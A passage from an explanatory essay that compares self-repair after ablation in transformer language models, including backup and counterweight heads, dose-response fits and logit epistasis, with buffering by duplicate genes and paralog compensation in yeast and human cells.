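Averages hide much of this variation. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair for a single head could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another. In the second case, the model gives the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. One head in Pythia-410M often had a substantial direct effect that was not clearly related to the damage from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, but Ahmad and colleagues dispute this.

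When repair is partial, ablation can usually still identify the most important components, because their effects are so much larger than the rest that even half of one is noticeable. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components, especially if later layers compensate for some of them much more than for others.

Rushing and Nanda also remark that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to undergo self-repair. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier in a text and "Mary" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the logit of "Smith". Previous-token heads, which record at each position which token came before it, don't seem to undergo self-repair either. Rushing and Nanda base this on informal observation, and experiments by Gong and colleagues on repeated sequences give some reason to doubt that it holds everywhere. Those experiments point to some spare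 capacity for the task, although they don't measure self-repair of direct effects.

### Later measurements

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair exactly. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John. In each of six Pythia models, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the margin between the names. The table divides the repair into three parts: suppression heads may subtract less from the right name, other heads and MLPs may contribute more, and normalisation may enlarge what remains.

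| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Repair from less suppression | Repair from other heads and MLPs | Repair from normalisation | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 32% |
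| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 32% |

The three smallest models slightly overcompensated, while the two largest restored only about a third of the loss. Similar totals can come from different sources. In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the repair came from reduced suppression, while in the 1-billion-parameter model it came almost entirely from other attention heads. A single head in the 1-billion-parameter model supplied at least 90% of the heads' positive response, which makes it perhaps the closest thing in these experiments to a gene's lone duplicate. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it took 34 heads to reach 90%. With only one trained model of each size, it is hard to know how much of this pattern is due to size and how much to chance differences between training runs.

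Attention heads can also provide substantial protection even when their net response is small. In the largest model, the changes in the other heads added up to only 0.07 logits, but the margin fell by a further 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 responding heads at their original outputs. They suggest that helpful and harmful changes in different heads may partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

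The 32% at 6.9 billion parameters is well below the 70% in Chinchilla, a model of nearly the same size, but the results don't necessarily conflict. McGrath's team ablated whole attention layers, used factual prompts, and measured the logit of one token, whereas Gupta's team ablated selected heads and measured a margin between two names, so no single percentage describes self-repair in language models of a given size.

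Gupta and colleagues also found compensation when they degraded heads' weights instead of overwriting their outputs. They rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410-million-parameter model to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. This damage resembles a mutation that weakens a gene more than ordinary ablation does, because it changes the stored weights and leaves a poorly working component in place.

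Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation after block ablation in an image model. As a control, the experiment used disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. The comparison showed that compensation depended on the content of the missing block, not just on the size of the disturbance.

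Erasure is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write into the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Random vectors with this many dimensions would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

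The researchers then changed how much of a layer's output the next layer received. The next layer opposed that output more strongly when they doubled it and less strongly when they reduced it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer acted a little like a backup, tending to write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model.

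Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts a model in a state it never enters in normal use, and that this last effect may have a separate cause. They also found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2. Since GPT-2 does show self-repair, correction by the next layer can't be the only source.

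## Whether the network reacts to damage or was already opposing the signal

Neighbouring layers can oppose each other in an undamaged model, which suggests that some self-repair is not a reaction to damage. If a component always subtracts part of an earlier signal, its contribution will appear to rise once that signal is gone. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that self-repair in general works this way. Three months earlier, Gong and colleagues had described the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant components that become active when the name movers fail.

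### One ablation, one dose

The argument depends on the dose scale, which describes changes to an earlier component's signal. A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes exactly the part that differs between a prompt and its twin, and −1 replaces the signal with the twin's. An ordinary ablation tests one point on this scale, and that point varies from prompt to prompt.

Zero ablation gives a dose of 0 only if the midpoint of the two activations is zero. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 over a balanced set of true and false statements. But the formula divides by the contrast between the two activations, so pairs with a small contrast get large doses, and Ahmad's team found magnitudes of up to 5.1. If the original statement is true, resampling from a balanced set is about equally likely to draw another true statement, which gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing,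 or a false one, which gives a dose near −1.

The paper's central claim is that a later component's contribution to the right answer, E, follows a straight line as the dose λ changes:

E = own + γλ.

A positive E supports the right answer and a negative E opposes it. The term own is the contribution at dose 0, which comes from information that reaches the component by other routes, and γ is the slope. Components with a negative slope are counterweights, whose contribution rises as the earlier signal weakens, and those with a positive slope are relays, whose contribution falls.

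Take the invented neuron from earlier, with an activation of 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false twin. Suppose an equally invented counterweight has own = −0.2 and γ = −0.5. On the true statement, the formula gives:

| Intervention on the neuron | Value written in | Dose | Counterweight's E | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +1 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Resampling from a similar true statement | 3.4 | +0.8 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
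| Mean ablation | 1.6 | +0.2 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1/3 | −0.03 | 0.67 |
| Resampling from a false statement | −2 | −1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The counterweight follows one fixed rule, yet the apparent repair ranges from 0.1 to 1. Some of this variation cancels when the repair is averaged over both statements. Writing zero into the neuron on the false statement gives a dose of +1/3 and a repair of 0.33, so the average over the pair is 0.5. Writing any other constant into the neuron would give the same average. The unknown dose therefore matters most for single prompts and unbalanced data sets.

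### A slope or a switch

A single ablation can't show whether a component responds gradually as the signal weakens or stays at its resting value until the signal falls below some level and only then begins to contribute. Reducing the signal by intermediate amounts can distinguish the two.

Ahmad and colleagues tested them on Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. They then chose other components whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of these, 81 came after the core, and two-thirds of those 81 were single MLP neurons. At each dose, they replaced a component's activation with the one it had on the twin statement when the core was at the mirror-image dose. E is the resulting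 fall in the margin.

The researchers fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. They then tested the lines on doses of +½ and −½, which were not used in the fit. The lines predicted 65% of the variance at these doses in Mistral and up to 91% in Llama. Normalisation explained very little of the compensation. The strongest counterweights behaved the same way in the models before instruction tuning, so the opposition dates from the original training on text.

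The test behind the figure of 68 checked whether each component's response had a slope, but not whether it was straight. The responses do bend slightly. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the half doses about six times better than the line, measured by squared error relative to the measurement noise. A component that stayed flat until half the signal had gone, and then caught up by dose 0, would miss its line at +½ by about a quarter of its total range. The median error was 9%, so sharp switches are unlikely for most of these components.

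Negative doses test a reversed signal rather than a lost one. At dose 0, the Gemma neuron whose contribution changed sign under a full swap was still at about −0.4, and the featured counterweights in the other three models also still opposed the right answer. Removing the core's signal weakened their opposition, but they supported the right answer only when the researchers wrote in the opposite signal. This is the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda described, and it appeared in all four models.

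To check that the slopes reflect the trained network and not the experiment, Ahmad's team used the weights alone to compare the direction in which the core writes with the directions each component reads. Components with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, the match does not distinguish counterweights from relays, and it correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope.

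These results come from one task, with the answer read at one position. The 52-to-16 split depends on how the team chose the components, which would have excluded any backup whose output had no obvious connection with words for truth. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 components stay on their lines.

### The name circuit on the same scale

Ahmad and colleagues ran the test in GPT-2 small on components that other researchers had chosen. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names in each sentence to make its twin. Ten heads of the known circuit come late enough to read the core's output. All ten had negative estimated slopes, and seven met the team's standard for a reliable and roughly linear response. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by head 11.2 at −0.13.

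Backups 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The response of the remaining head, 11.10, fell and then rose as the dose dropped. It depends partly on what 10.7 has already suppressed. When the team also held 10.7 at its swapped value, the line's fit to 11.10 improved from an R² of 0.41 to 0.97. A component that seems not to respond linearly may therefore be responding to another component in between.

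The name movers seem to influence these heads through their query weights, which help determine where each head attends. The slopes correlated at 0.82 with a match between the core's output and each head's query weights, but there was no such relationship for key or value weights. This agrees with an earlier experiment in which McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' signal to the negative heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 then attended almost equally to the two names, with average differences of 0.08 and 0.0006.

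One of the seven heads, 10.0, is a name mover. It copies the right name in the intact model, so a negative slope doesn't necessarily mean a head opposes the right answer.

### Opposed, dormant or both

In both accounts, the fixed weights already provide for compensation. The accounts differ on what a compensating component does in the intact model, and the same dispute arises about cells. If the component was opposing the signal, its contribution in the intact model should be negative, and if it was dormant, its contribution should be about zero.

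A straight-line fit can't show whether the network reacts to damage or was already opposing the signal. Gong and colleagues' formula for a perfectly dormant backup illustrates this. The logits contain the term [q + (1 − q)b]w, where q is 1 while the name movers work and 0 after their removal. If q falls gradually and the backup's output b is 1, ablating the backup removes (1 − q)w, which is zero at q = 1, half of w at q = 0.5 and all of w at q = 0. This is the affine law with own = 1 and γ = −1. The negative slope makes the backup a counterweight, even though it opposes nothing in the intact model.

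At least one component in Mistral, a neuron that promotes words such as "wrong" and "incorrect", looks much like this. It has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so by the fitted line it contributes 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at dose 0. The neuron is nearly silent because two influences on it cancel, and it becomes useful when one of them disappears. "Dormant" and "counterweight" both describe it fairly well.

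Gong's team also weakened the name movers by scaling down their outputs in steps of a quarter. The table shows the average margin lost from ablating a single backup at each step.

| Name movers' remaining output | Average effect of ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.104 |

The effect rises in almost equal steps, which is evidence against a sudden switch. It also starts at nearly half its final size, so on average these heads were neither inactive nor opposing the right name at the start.

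The answer varies by head. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 already oppose the correct name in the intact model. Head 10.2 is closer to reacting to damage, since its effect is small until the name movers are removed.

The results conflict most directly over head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues present as an example of a dormant backup. They removed all three name movers, while Ahmad's team swapped the signals of two and left head 10.0 free to respond. A second version of Ahmad's analysis, which used a different reference value for the later heads, found reliable slopes for all ten. The evidence that head 10.6 doesn't respond is therefore weak.

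Rushing and Nanda had already suggested why a helpful head might contribute more as the name movers weaken. Backups and name movers may respond to the same cue in the residual stream, and the name movers, most of which run first, may erase it after using it. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream as it was before the name movers ran, the backups began to copy names. They also found backups copying names on more general text. If this is right, many backups are ordinary name movers whose cue has usually been erased by the time they run, so neither "dormant" nor "opposed" describes them well.

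### When the slope depends on the rest of the sentence

A fixed slope also can't explain why head 9.9 matters so much more in a sentence with unrelated names (2.58 logits) than in the normal one (0.29). Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference, about −2.3, an interaction effect. If Y is the margin, they define it as

interaction = Y(head and rest normal) − Y(only head normal) − Y(only rest normal) + Y(neither normal).

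They prove that the interaction is zero if everything after the head is affine, meaning that its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. A counterweight that always contributes −0.7x is affine, so with it, adding or removing x would change the logit by 0.3x in either sentence. The large interaction for head 9.9 shows that the opposition to it depends on what else the model is processing.

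Copy suppression is a likely explanation, because head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" by attending to an earlier "Mary". A sentence with unrelated names has no earlier "Mary", so head 9.9's output can take full effect.

This is consistent with the straight lines. When Vaidyanathan's team moved head 9.9's output gradually towards its value in the other sentence, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The response can be nearly linear in one head's output while its slope depends on the rest of the sentence. A slope measured on one task may therefore not hold on another, even with the same weights.

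Interactions can also work against repair. Ablating all the heads outside the name circuit lowers the margin by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already ablated. As a group, these 118 heads help while the circuit works but push the output towards the wrong name once it is ablated, so it seems wrong to call them a reserve.

A more decisive experiment would reduce the name movers' signal in small steps from +1 to 0 and track each later head separately. A head that had been opposing the right name would start below zero and rise steadily. A backup that responds in proportion would start near zero and rise steadily, while one that acts as a switch would stay flat before rising. The experiment would also need to track individual sentences, because the existing curves are averages, and a head that switched on at a different signal level in each sentence would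 still produce a smooth average. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that had almost no coupling in the intact model and activated only under ablation would contradict their account, and that their results don't rule one out.

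## How duplicate genes mask the loss of a gene

Yeast geneticists usually delete a gene instead of weakening it in steps, so they look for backups by comparing single deletions with double deletions. To do this, they need to predict the combined effect of deleting two unrelated genes.

### The fitness of a double mutant

A strain's fitness, W, is its growth rate divided by that of unmodified yeast, so 1 means normal growth and 0 means none. If two genes have nothing to do with each other, deleting one should slow growth by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. The expected fitness of the double mutant is then the product of the two single fitnesses, and epistasis is the gap between the observed and expected values:

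ε = W(AB) − W(A) × W(B).

Suppose yeast has a fitness of 0.95 without gene A and 0.90 without gene B. The expected fitness without both is the product, 0.855. If the double mutant's fitness is only 0.50, epistasis is −0.355. Negative epistasis means that losing both genes harms the cell more than expected from the single deletions, as would happen if each gene had been covering for the other. When two deletions are survivable separately but lethal together, geneticists call the effect synthetic lethality. BDF1 and BDF2 are an extreme case, because deleting either gene leaves fitness near 1 while deleting both reduces it to 0, giving an epistasis of about −1.

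Epistasis can also be positive. If A and B are two steps in one pathway, losing either stops the pathway, so losing the other as well does no further harm. If both single mutants and the double mutant have a fitness of 0.7, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and epistasis is +0.21.

Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, checked the product rule on 90 pairs of unrelated single-copy genes. Only two pairs grew significantly worse than predicted, about as many as chance would produce. They also defined a degree of redundancy,

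R = [W(A) × W(B) − W(AB)] / [1 − W(AB)],

which divides the unexpected part of the loss by the whole loss. In the first example R is 0.355/0.5, or 0.71. Roughly 71% of what the two genes contribute to growth is therefore safe as long as one of them remains.

### The same measure for logits

Components of a transformer add their contributions to a logit, so the expected effect of ablating two of them is the sum of the separate effects. If D is the drop in the logit or margin, the excess damage is

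D(AB) − D(A) − D(B).

Based on Gong and colleagues' figures, the excess damage from removing both the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small is 0.72. Geneticists would subtract the expected margin from the observed one and get an epistasis of −0.72. Both values mean that removing the two groups together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

Ablating two components whose contributions overlap does less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Suppose one head writes a cue, and a later head reads it and raises the correct name's logit by 1. Ablating either head or both lowers that logit by 1, because each ablation removes the same contribution. The excess damage is 1 − 2 = −1, which corresponds to the positive epistasis between two steps in a pathway.

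Counterweights also produce excess damage, so excess damage alone does not identify a backup. In the earlier example of erasure, a later component subtracts 0.7 of whatever an early one adds. If the early component adds 1, ablating it lowers the logit by 0.3, ablating the later one raises it by 0.7, and ablating both lowers it by 0.3. The excess damage is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7, which a backup could also produce. Only ablating the later component by itself distinguishes the two cases, since this improves the output if the component is a counterweight but changes nothing if it is a dormant backup.

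Whether two heads appear to back each other up also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a model is choosing between two names, and two unrelated heads each add 2 to the right name's logit margin of 4. In logits, the effect of removing both heads is the sum of their separate effects. But the probability of the right name is 98% with both heads, 88% with one and 50% with neither. Removing either head alone lowers it by 10 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 48, which looks like strong mutual backup. An experiment that measures probability or accuracy can therefore find backups where there are none.

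### How much duplicates help

Even a newly copied gene, which should be an ideal spare, can give only modest protection against random mutations. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, which tests the proposal that duplication frees genes to evolve, reports the effects of such mutations in cells with one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. The mutations abolished fluorescence in 73.7% of variants with one copy and 59% of those with two. If each copy fails independently with a probability of 0.74, both fail with a probability of 0.74², or 55%, which is close to the observed 59%. The protection was modest because the mutations struck both copies, whereas a knockout leaves the second copy intact.

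Duplicates in natural genomes have had time to diverge. Hannay, Marcotte and Vogel (2008), in *Buffering by gene duplicates*, credit Gu and colleagues with the estimate that duplicates account for 23 to 59% of the yeast genes that the cell can do without. Other estimates that they cite are lower, at 15 to 28%. Their own comparison covered eleven organisms, from bacteria to the mouse, and used a simpler measure:

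C = P(survival if the gene has a duplicate) / P(survival if it has none) − 1.

Duplicates significantly improved the chance of survival in nine of the eleven, but never by more than 13%. In yeast, where C was 0.12, about 87% of duplicated genes were dispensable, compared with 78% of single-copy genes. The effect was often larger among highly active genes, reaching 23% in the bacterium *E. coli*. In the mouse, duplicated genes were slightly less dispensable than single-copy genes, but the data came from separate experiments on a minority of genes, which may not be typical.

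Single knockouts can't show why duplicated genes are more dispensable. Less important genes may have been more likely to be duplicated, or the two copies may have divided the original gene's functions between them, so that each matters in fewer conditions. Deleting both copies is a more direct test. Dean's team did this for 201 pairs of yeast duplicates. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* (Li, Yuan and Zhang, 2010) analysed 494 pairs, excluding genes for the ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins. It treated pairs created by an ancient duplication of the whole yeast genome separately from pairs that arose in smaller duplications.

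| Yeast gene pairs | Analysis | Pairs | Share with significant negative epistasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomal duplicates | Dean and colleagues | 36 | 83% |
| Other duplicates | Dean and colleagues | 165 | 24% |
| Unrelated single-copy genes | Dean and colleagues | 90 | 2% |
| Whole-genome duplicates | Li and colleagues | 266 | 39.5% |
| Small-scale duplicates | Li and colleagues | 228 | 18.4% |
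| Random pairs | Li and colleagues | repeated samples of 1,000 | 7% |

Duplicate genes buffer each other far more often than unrelated genes do, but most pairs outside the ribosome show no sign of buffering. Dean's percentages may also be somewhat high, because the team left out 32 pairs in which losing one particular gene of the two is fatal by itself.

A shared role in the cell doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference. As a further control, Dean and colleagues tested pairs of non-duplicate genes that all help yeast survive DNA damage. When the cells grew without the damaging drug, R exceeded 0.29 in 17% of these pairs, compared with half of the 30 duplicate pairs in which the team could measure R. Some of the buffering between duplicates probably comes from functions that both genes have kept from their common ancestor.

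The evidence from humans is less direct. Dandage and Landry used screens that had disabled genes one at a time in 455 human cell lines. In every line, losing a gene with a paralog was on average less harmful than losing a single-copy gene. *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* reports that genes with a 90% identical relative are about a third as likely to carry known disease mutations as genes with only remote relatives. Both results fit buffering, but neither comes from disabling both copies, so they don't rule out the other explanations.

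### Pairs that cover for each other while doing different jobs

In *Backup without redundancy*, Ihmels, Collins and colleagues (2007) used maps of epistasis that recorded how each yeast gene interacts with hundreds of others. Deletion had little or no effect for 67% of genes with exactly one duplicate, compared with 47% of single-copy genes. In a set of about 90 duplicated genes, that difference amounts to 17 extra dispensable genes. Of the 59 dispensable duplicates, 17 also had strongly negative epistasis with their paralog, so buffering could account for the whole excess. The other 42 must be dispensable for other reasons.

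Ihmels's team put the overall contribution of duplicates to yeast's tolerance of deletions at about 25%, near the bottom of Gu's range. But 17 of 59 is a share of the dispensable duplicates only. The data also contained roughly 140 dispensable single-copy genes, and counting those brings the share below 10%. (The analysis left out gene families with more than two members, which may hold further backups.)

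The maps also show that the backup is incomplete. The buffering duplicates had as many negative interactions with other genes as ordinary genes did. If a gene had a perfect spare, deleting it would do harm only when the spare was deleted too. A duplicate's pattern of interactions usually resembled some unrelated gene's more than its own paralog's. Even two pairs of histone genes with identical protein-coding sequences within each pair showed differences in interactions between the twins. Cells need large amounts of histones, the proteins that package DNA, so one copy of the gene is not always enough.

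Li and colleagues object that comparing whole profiles understates the relevant similarity, since two genes can compensate for each other's loss if they share just one function. They scored each pair only by its most similar recorded functions. This score alone predicted, with an AUC of 0.70, which pairs buffer against gene loss, and adding sequence and activity data raised the AUC to 0.74.

Duplicate genes can make proteins that do the same chemistry but have largely different jobs in a normal cell. In yeast, the proteins Stv1 and Vph1 both pump acid into compartments of the cell, but Vph1 works in the vacuole and Stv1 elsewhere. Cells without Vph1 grow somewhat poorly. When experimenters made these cells produce extra Stv1, some of it moved to the vacuole and growth recovered.

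### Competition and dependency

Diverged duplicates can also take over without becoming more abundant. Diss, Gagnon-Arsenault and colleagues measured how strongly 112 yeast proteins (56 pairs of paralogs) bound their partners before and after each protein's paralog was lost (*Gene duplication can impart fragility, not robustness*, 2017). In 22 pairs, the remaining protein bound more strongly to at least some partners, and usually only one member of the pair could compensate like this.

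The likely cause is competition for the same binding partners. In normal cells, the compensating protein usually bound these partners weakly or not at all, while its paralog bound them more strongly. To test this, the team overproduced the weaker-binding protein in five pairs. At the highest level of overproduction, 41 of the 79 interactions tested between its paralog and other proteins weakened more than a control interaction did. Increased gene activity explained few if any of the 22 cases.

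The yeast proteins Hst1 and Sir2 are an especially clear example. Hst1 is part of a complex, built around the protein Sum1, that keeps certain genes switched off. Deleting Sum1 turns these genes on strongly, but deleting Hst1 has a much weaker effect, partly because Sir2 takes its place in the complex. Sir2 normally has other functions and helps to silence these genes only when Hst1 is missing. Hickman and Rusche described this substitution in *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness*, and *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes* summarises the result.

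In 19 of the 56 pairs, Diss and colleagues found that when one protein disappeared, the other lost some of its own interactions, the reverse of compensation. Many of these paralogs bind each other, and the dependent protein often becomes scarcer without its partner, apparently because binding stabilises it. Such pairs tend to descend from a protein that bound to copies of itself. After its gene was duplicated, the two versions bound to each other instead and came to work as a unit, which left the cell with two genes that could fail rather than one.

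Dandage and Landry found that in human cells, losing a paralog that binds its duplicate was more harmful, on average, than losing one that doesn't. However, paralogs that bind each other are also more active and bind more proteins overall, and both traits are associated with greater harm when a gene is lost. These traits explain much of the difference, so binding between paralogs may not be the main cause.

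Dependency resembles the breakage that Rushing and Nanda observed in language models, where later components do worse after an ablation. It should also be recognisable in double knockouts. If losing A already disables B, deleting B as well has little further effect, so the epistasis is zero or positive.

### Backup from unrelated parts

Hannay's team notes that of the gene pairs whose joint loss makes yeast sick or kills it, only 2% have detectably similar sequences. This is compatible with the high rates of such harm among duplicates, because duplicates are a tiny fraction of the about 18 million pairs that yeast's 6,000 genes form. Unrelated genes can therefore make up nearly all the harmful pairs, even though losing any given unrelated pair is unlikely to harm the yeast.

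Alternative pathways are a common form of backup. A cell in rich medium can import a nutrient or make it, so the genes for making a nutrient tend to have negative epistasis with the genes for importing it, as Ihmels and colleagues point out. Shared ancestry can't explain this, because the enzymes and transporters involved are unrelated and do different kinds of work.

The biologist Andreas Wagner calls the more general case distributed robustness, in which many different parts contribute to a function, so the system can lose one of them. This overlaps with what Whitacre and Bender call degeneracy, in which dissimilar parts share some functions. Wagner judges distributed robustness at least as important as duplicate genes for robustness to mutation. The small values of C in Hannay's comparison support this judgment, since most dispensable genes must be dispensable for some reason other than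 having a duplicate.

### What a backup head resembles

The mechanism of a backup head looks most like that of Sir2. Head 10.2 always has the weights that let it copy "Mary", just as Sir2 can always join the Sum1 complex, but in both cases the component that normally does the job keeps the backup from doing much of it. If Rushing and Nanda are right that the name movers erase a cue that the backups also use, the mechanism is even more like competition for a binding partner.

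Sir2 and Hst1 can replace each other because they inherited a common ability from one gene, but nobody knows of a copying event that produced the backup heads. A head's similarity to the name movers is also a poor predictor of whether it compensates, and much of the repair comes from the negative heads. The circuit as a whole seems best described as distributed robustness, in which unlike parts together maintain an output.

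Within that group, the backups proper are best described as degenerate. They perform the same operation as the name movers, whereas an enzyme and a transporter perform different operations from each other, but they attend to different names in the intact model and respond by different amounts. Félix and Wagner, in *Robustness and evolution*, stress that a trait is robust only to particular disturbances. That caution applies here because almost all the evidence on these heads comes from one kind of sentence. Following the method of Ihmels and colleagues, researchers could ablate a backup head together with heads that serve quite different tasks to learn whether it has its own function, as most buffering genes do.

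## Compensation triggered by damage in cells and in networks

Sir2 can substitute for Hst1 without becoming more abundant. Some other proteins do become more abundant when the cell loses their paralogs, and biologists have found at least two causes. In need-based upregulation, a cell makes more of a protein because it is short of what the protein supplies. In transcriptional adaptation, the breakdown of a messenger RNA raises the activity of genes with similar sequences, whether or not the cell is short of anything.

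### More protein when the cell needs it

DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010), in *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion*, measured how the amount of a yeast protein changes when the cell lacks its paralog. They attached a green fluorescent tag to the protein and grew two strains together, one normal and one without the paralog's gene. A second tag, cyan in one strain and red in the other, let them tell the cells apart. They defined the response as

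R = log₂(amount without the paralog / amount with it),

so R is 1 if the protein doubles and 0 if nothing changes.

The green tag was bright enough to measure accurately in 202 strains. Of these, 29 (about 15%) showed a significant response, with the protein increasing in 23 and decreasing in 6. The median increase was 1.7-fold and the largest was more than 20-fold. Control strains, which paired tagged proteins with deletions of unrelated genes, showed no significant responses.

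Suppose two interchangeable paralogs each supply 100 units. If a cell loses one, a 1.7-fold increase in the other brings the total to 170 units, which restores 70% of what the cell lost.

Almost all the proteins that increased belonged to pairs with strongly negative epistasis. This suggested that a protein responds only if the cell needs the pair's function, and DeLuna and colleagues tested this by changing the growth medium. Lys20 is an enzyme that helps make the amino acid lysine. It increased when cells without its paralog, Lys21, had to make their own lysine, but not when the medium supplied it. Supplying asparagine likewise prevented the increase in the enzyme Asn2, and supplying serine prevented the increase in Ser33. With one exception, adding a different amino acid didn't prevent the increase.

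Cells with Lys21 deleted lack it whether or not the medium contains lysine, so its absence alone can't be the signal. More likely, a shortage of lysine raises the activity of the genes for making it, including the gene for Lys20. Undamaged cells control many pathways this way.

The response can also require two conditions at once. Gpd2, an enzyme that helps yeast survive in salty surroundings, increased when cells both lacked its paralog and were under salt stress, but not under either condition alone. Testing only unstressed cells would therefore miss the response.

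The nutrient test covers only three enzymes, and others may respond for a different reason. Hxk1, which processes glucose, increases when the cell loses its paralog Hxk2. The response disappears when yeast grows on ethanol instead of glucose, apparently because the cell no longer needs either enzyme. But Hxk2 also helps to repress the gene for Hxk1, so losing Hxk2 may directly lift that repression. On ethanol, Hxk1 is already abundant in normal cells, so losing Hxk2 can increase it only slightly.

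### One missing enzyme and a whole pathway

Vande Zande, Siddiq and colleagues (2023), in *Active compensation for changes in TDH3 expression mediated by direct regulators*, traced one case of compensation to the proteins that control it. The yeast genes TDH1, TDH2 and TDH3 encode versions of one enzyme in glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down sugar. Deleting TDH3 reduces fitness to 93–98% of normal and deleting TDH2 has little effect, but cells lacking both genes grow at about 20% of the normal rate.

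Across strains in which TDH3 was active at 0, 20, 50, 85 or 135% of its normal level, TDH2's activity rose as TDH3's fell. In the 135% strain, TDH2 was less active than normal, so it adjusts in both directions.

Two regulatory proteins, Rap1 and Gcr1, activate both TDH3 and TDH2. As TDH3 became less active, the gene for Gcr1 became more active. TDH2 activity didn't increase in strains whose Rap1 or Gcr1 was too impaired to activate TDH3 normally. Damaging the Gcr1 binding sites next to TDH2 also largely prevented the increase. Vande Zande and colleagues attribute the increase to the feedback that normally regulates glycolysis, though they didn't identify the signal that raises Gcr1.

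This feedback also activates genes that can't replace TDH3. Eight genes for neighbouring steps in glycolysis became more active, as did a fluorescent reporter gene that the researchers had placed under a normal copy of TDH3's control region. TDH2 compensates because it performs the missing step and shares regulators with the rest of the pathway.

TDH1 responded differently. It increased slightly, by similar amounts, when TDH3 was at 85, 50 or 20%, but sharply when TDH3 was absent. This response didn't require Gcr1 and may be a reaction to slow growth.

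### Compensation in human tumours

In *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025) looked for similar changes in human cells. They began with a laboratory cell line in which single genes had disabling mutations. Among 46 pairs of paralogs, the remaining protein increased in 14 and decreased in 3. These figures overstate how common compensation is, because the team favoured genes that seemed likely to show it.

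A broader analysis covered 930 tumours and 5,128 possible responses. Losing one copy of a gene was associated with more of the paralogous protein in 12% of cases and less in 10%. These are correlations, and some tumours may have survived the loss because they already had plenty of the paralog.

In yeast, changes in messenger RNA could explain most of the protein changes that DeLuna's team checked. In the tumours, about half of the proteins that increased showed no significant increase in their messenger RNA. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that many of these proteins last longer instead. Cells often make more subunits of a protein complex than they can use and destroy the surplus. If two paralogs compete for a place in the complex and one is lost, more of the other joins the complex and is not destroyed, so it becomes more abundant even though the cell makes no more of it.

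The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Proteins that increased in this way had a median of 12 known sites for ubiquitin, a tag that can mark a protein for destruction, compared with 8 for proteins whose compensation appeared only in messenger RNA.

### Transcriptional adaptation

Transcriptional adaptation begins with damaged RNA. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, propose roughly this sequence for mouse and human cells:

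1. A mutation puts a stop signal too early in a gene, and the gene's messenger RNA carries the same premature stop.
2. The cell starts to build a protein from the RNA, reaches the premature stop and destroys the faulty RNA.
3. Some of the fragments bind to a protein called ILF3 and enter the nucleus with it.
4. There they pair with RNA at genes whose sequences resemble the mutated gene's.
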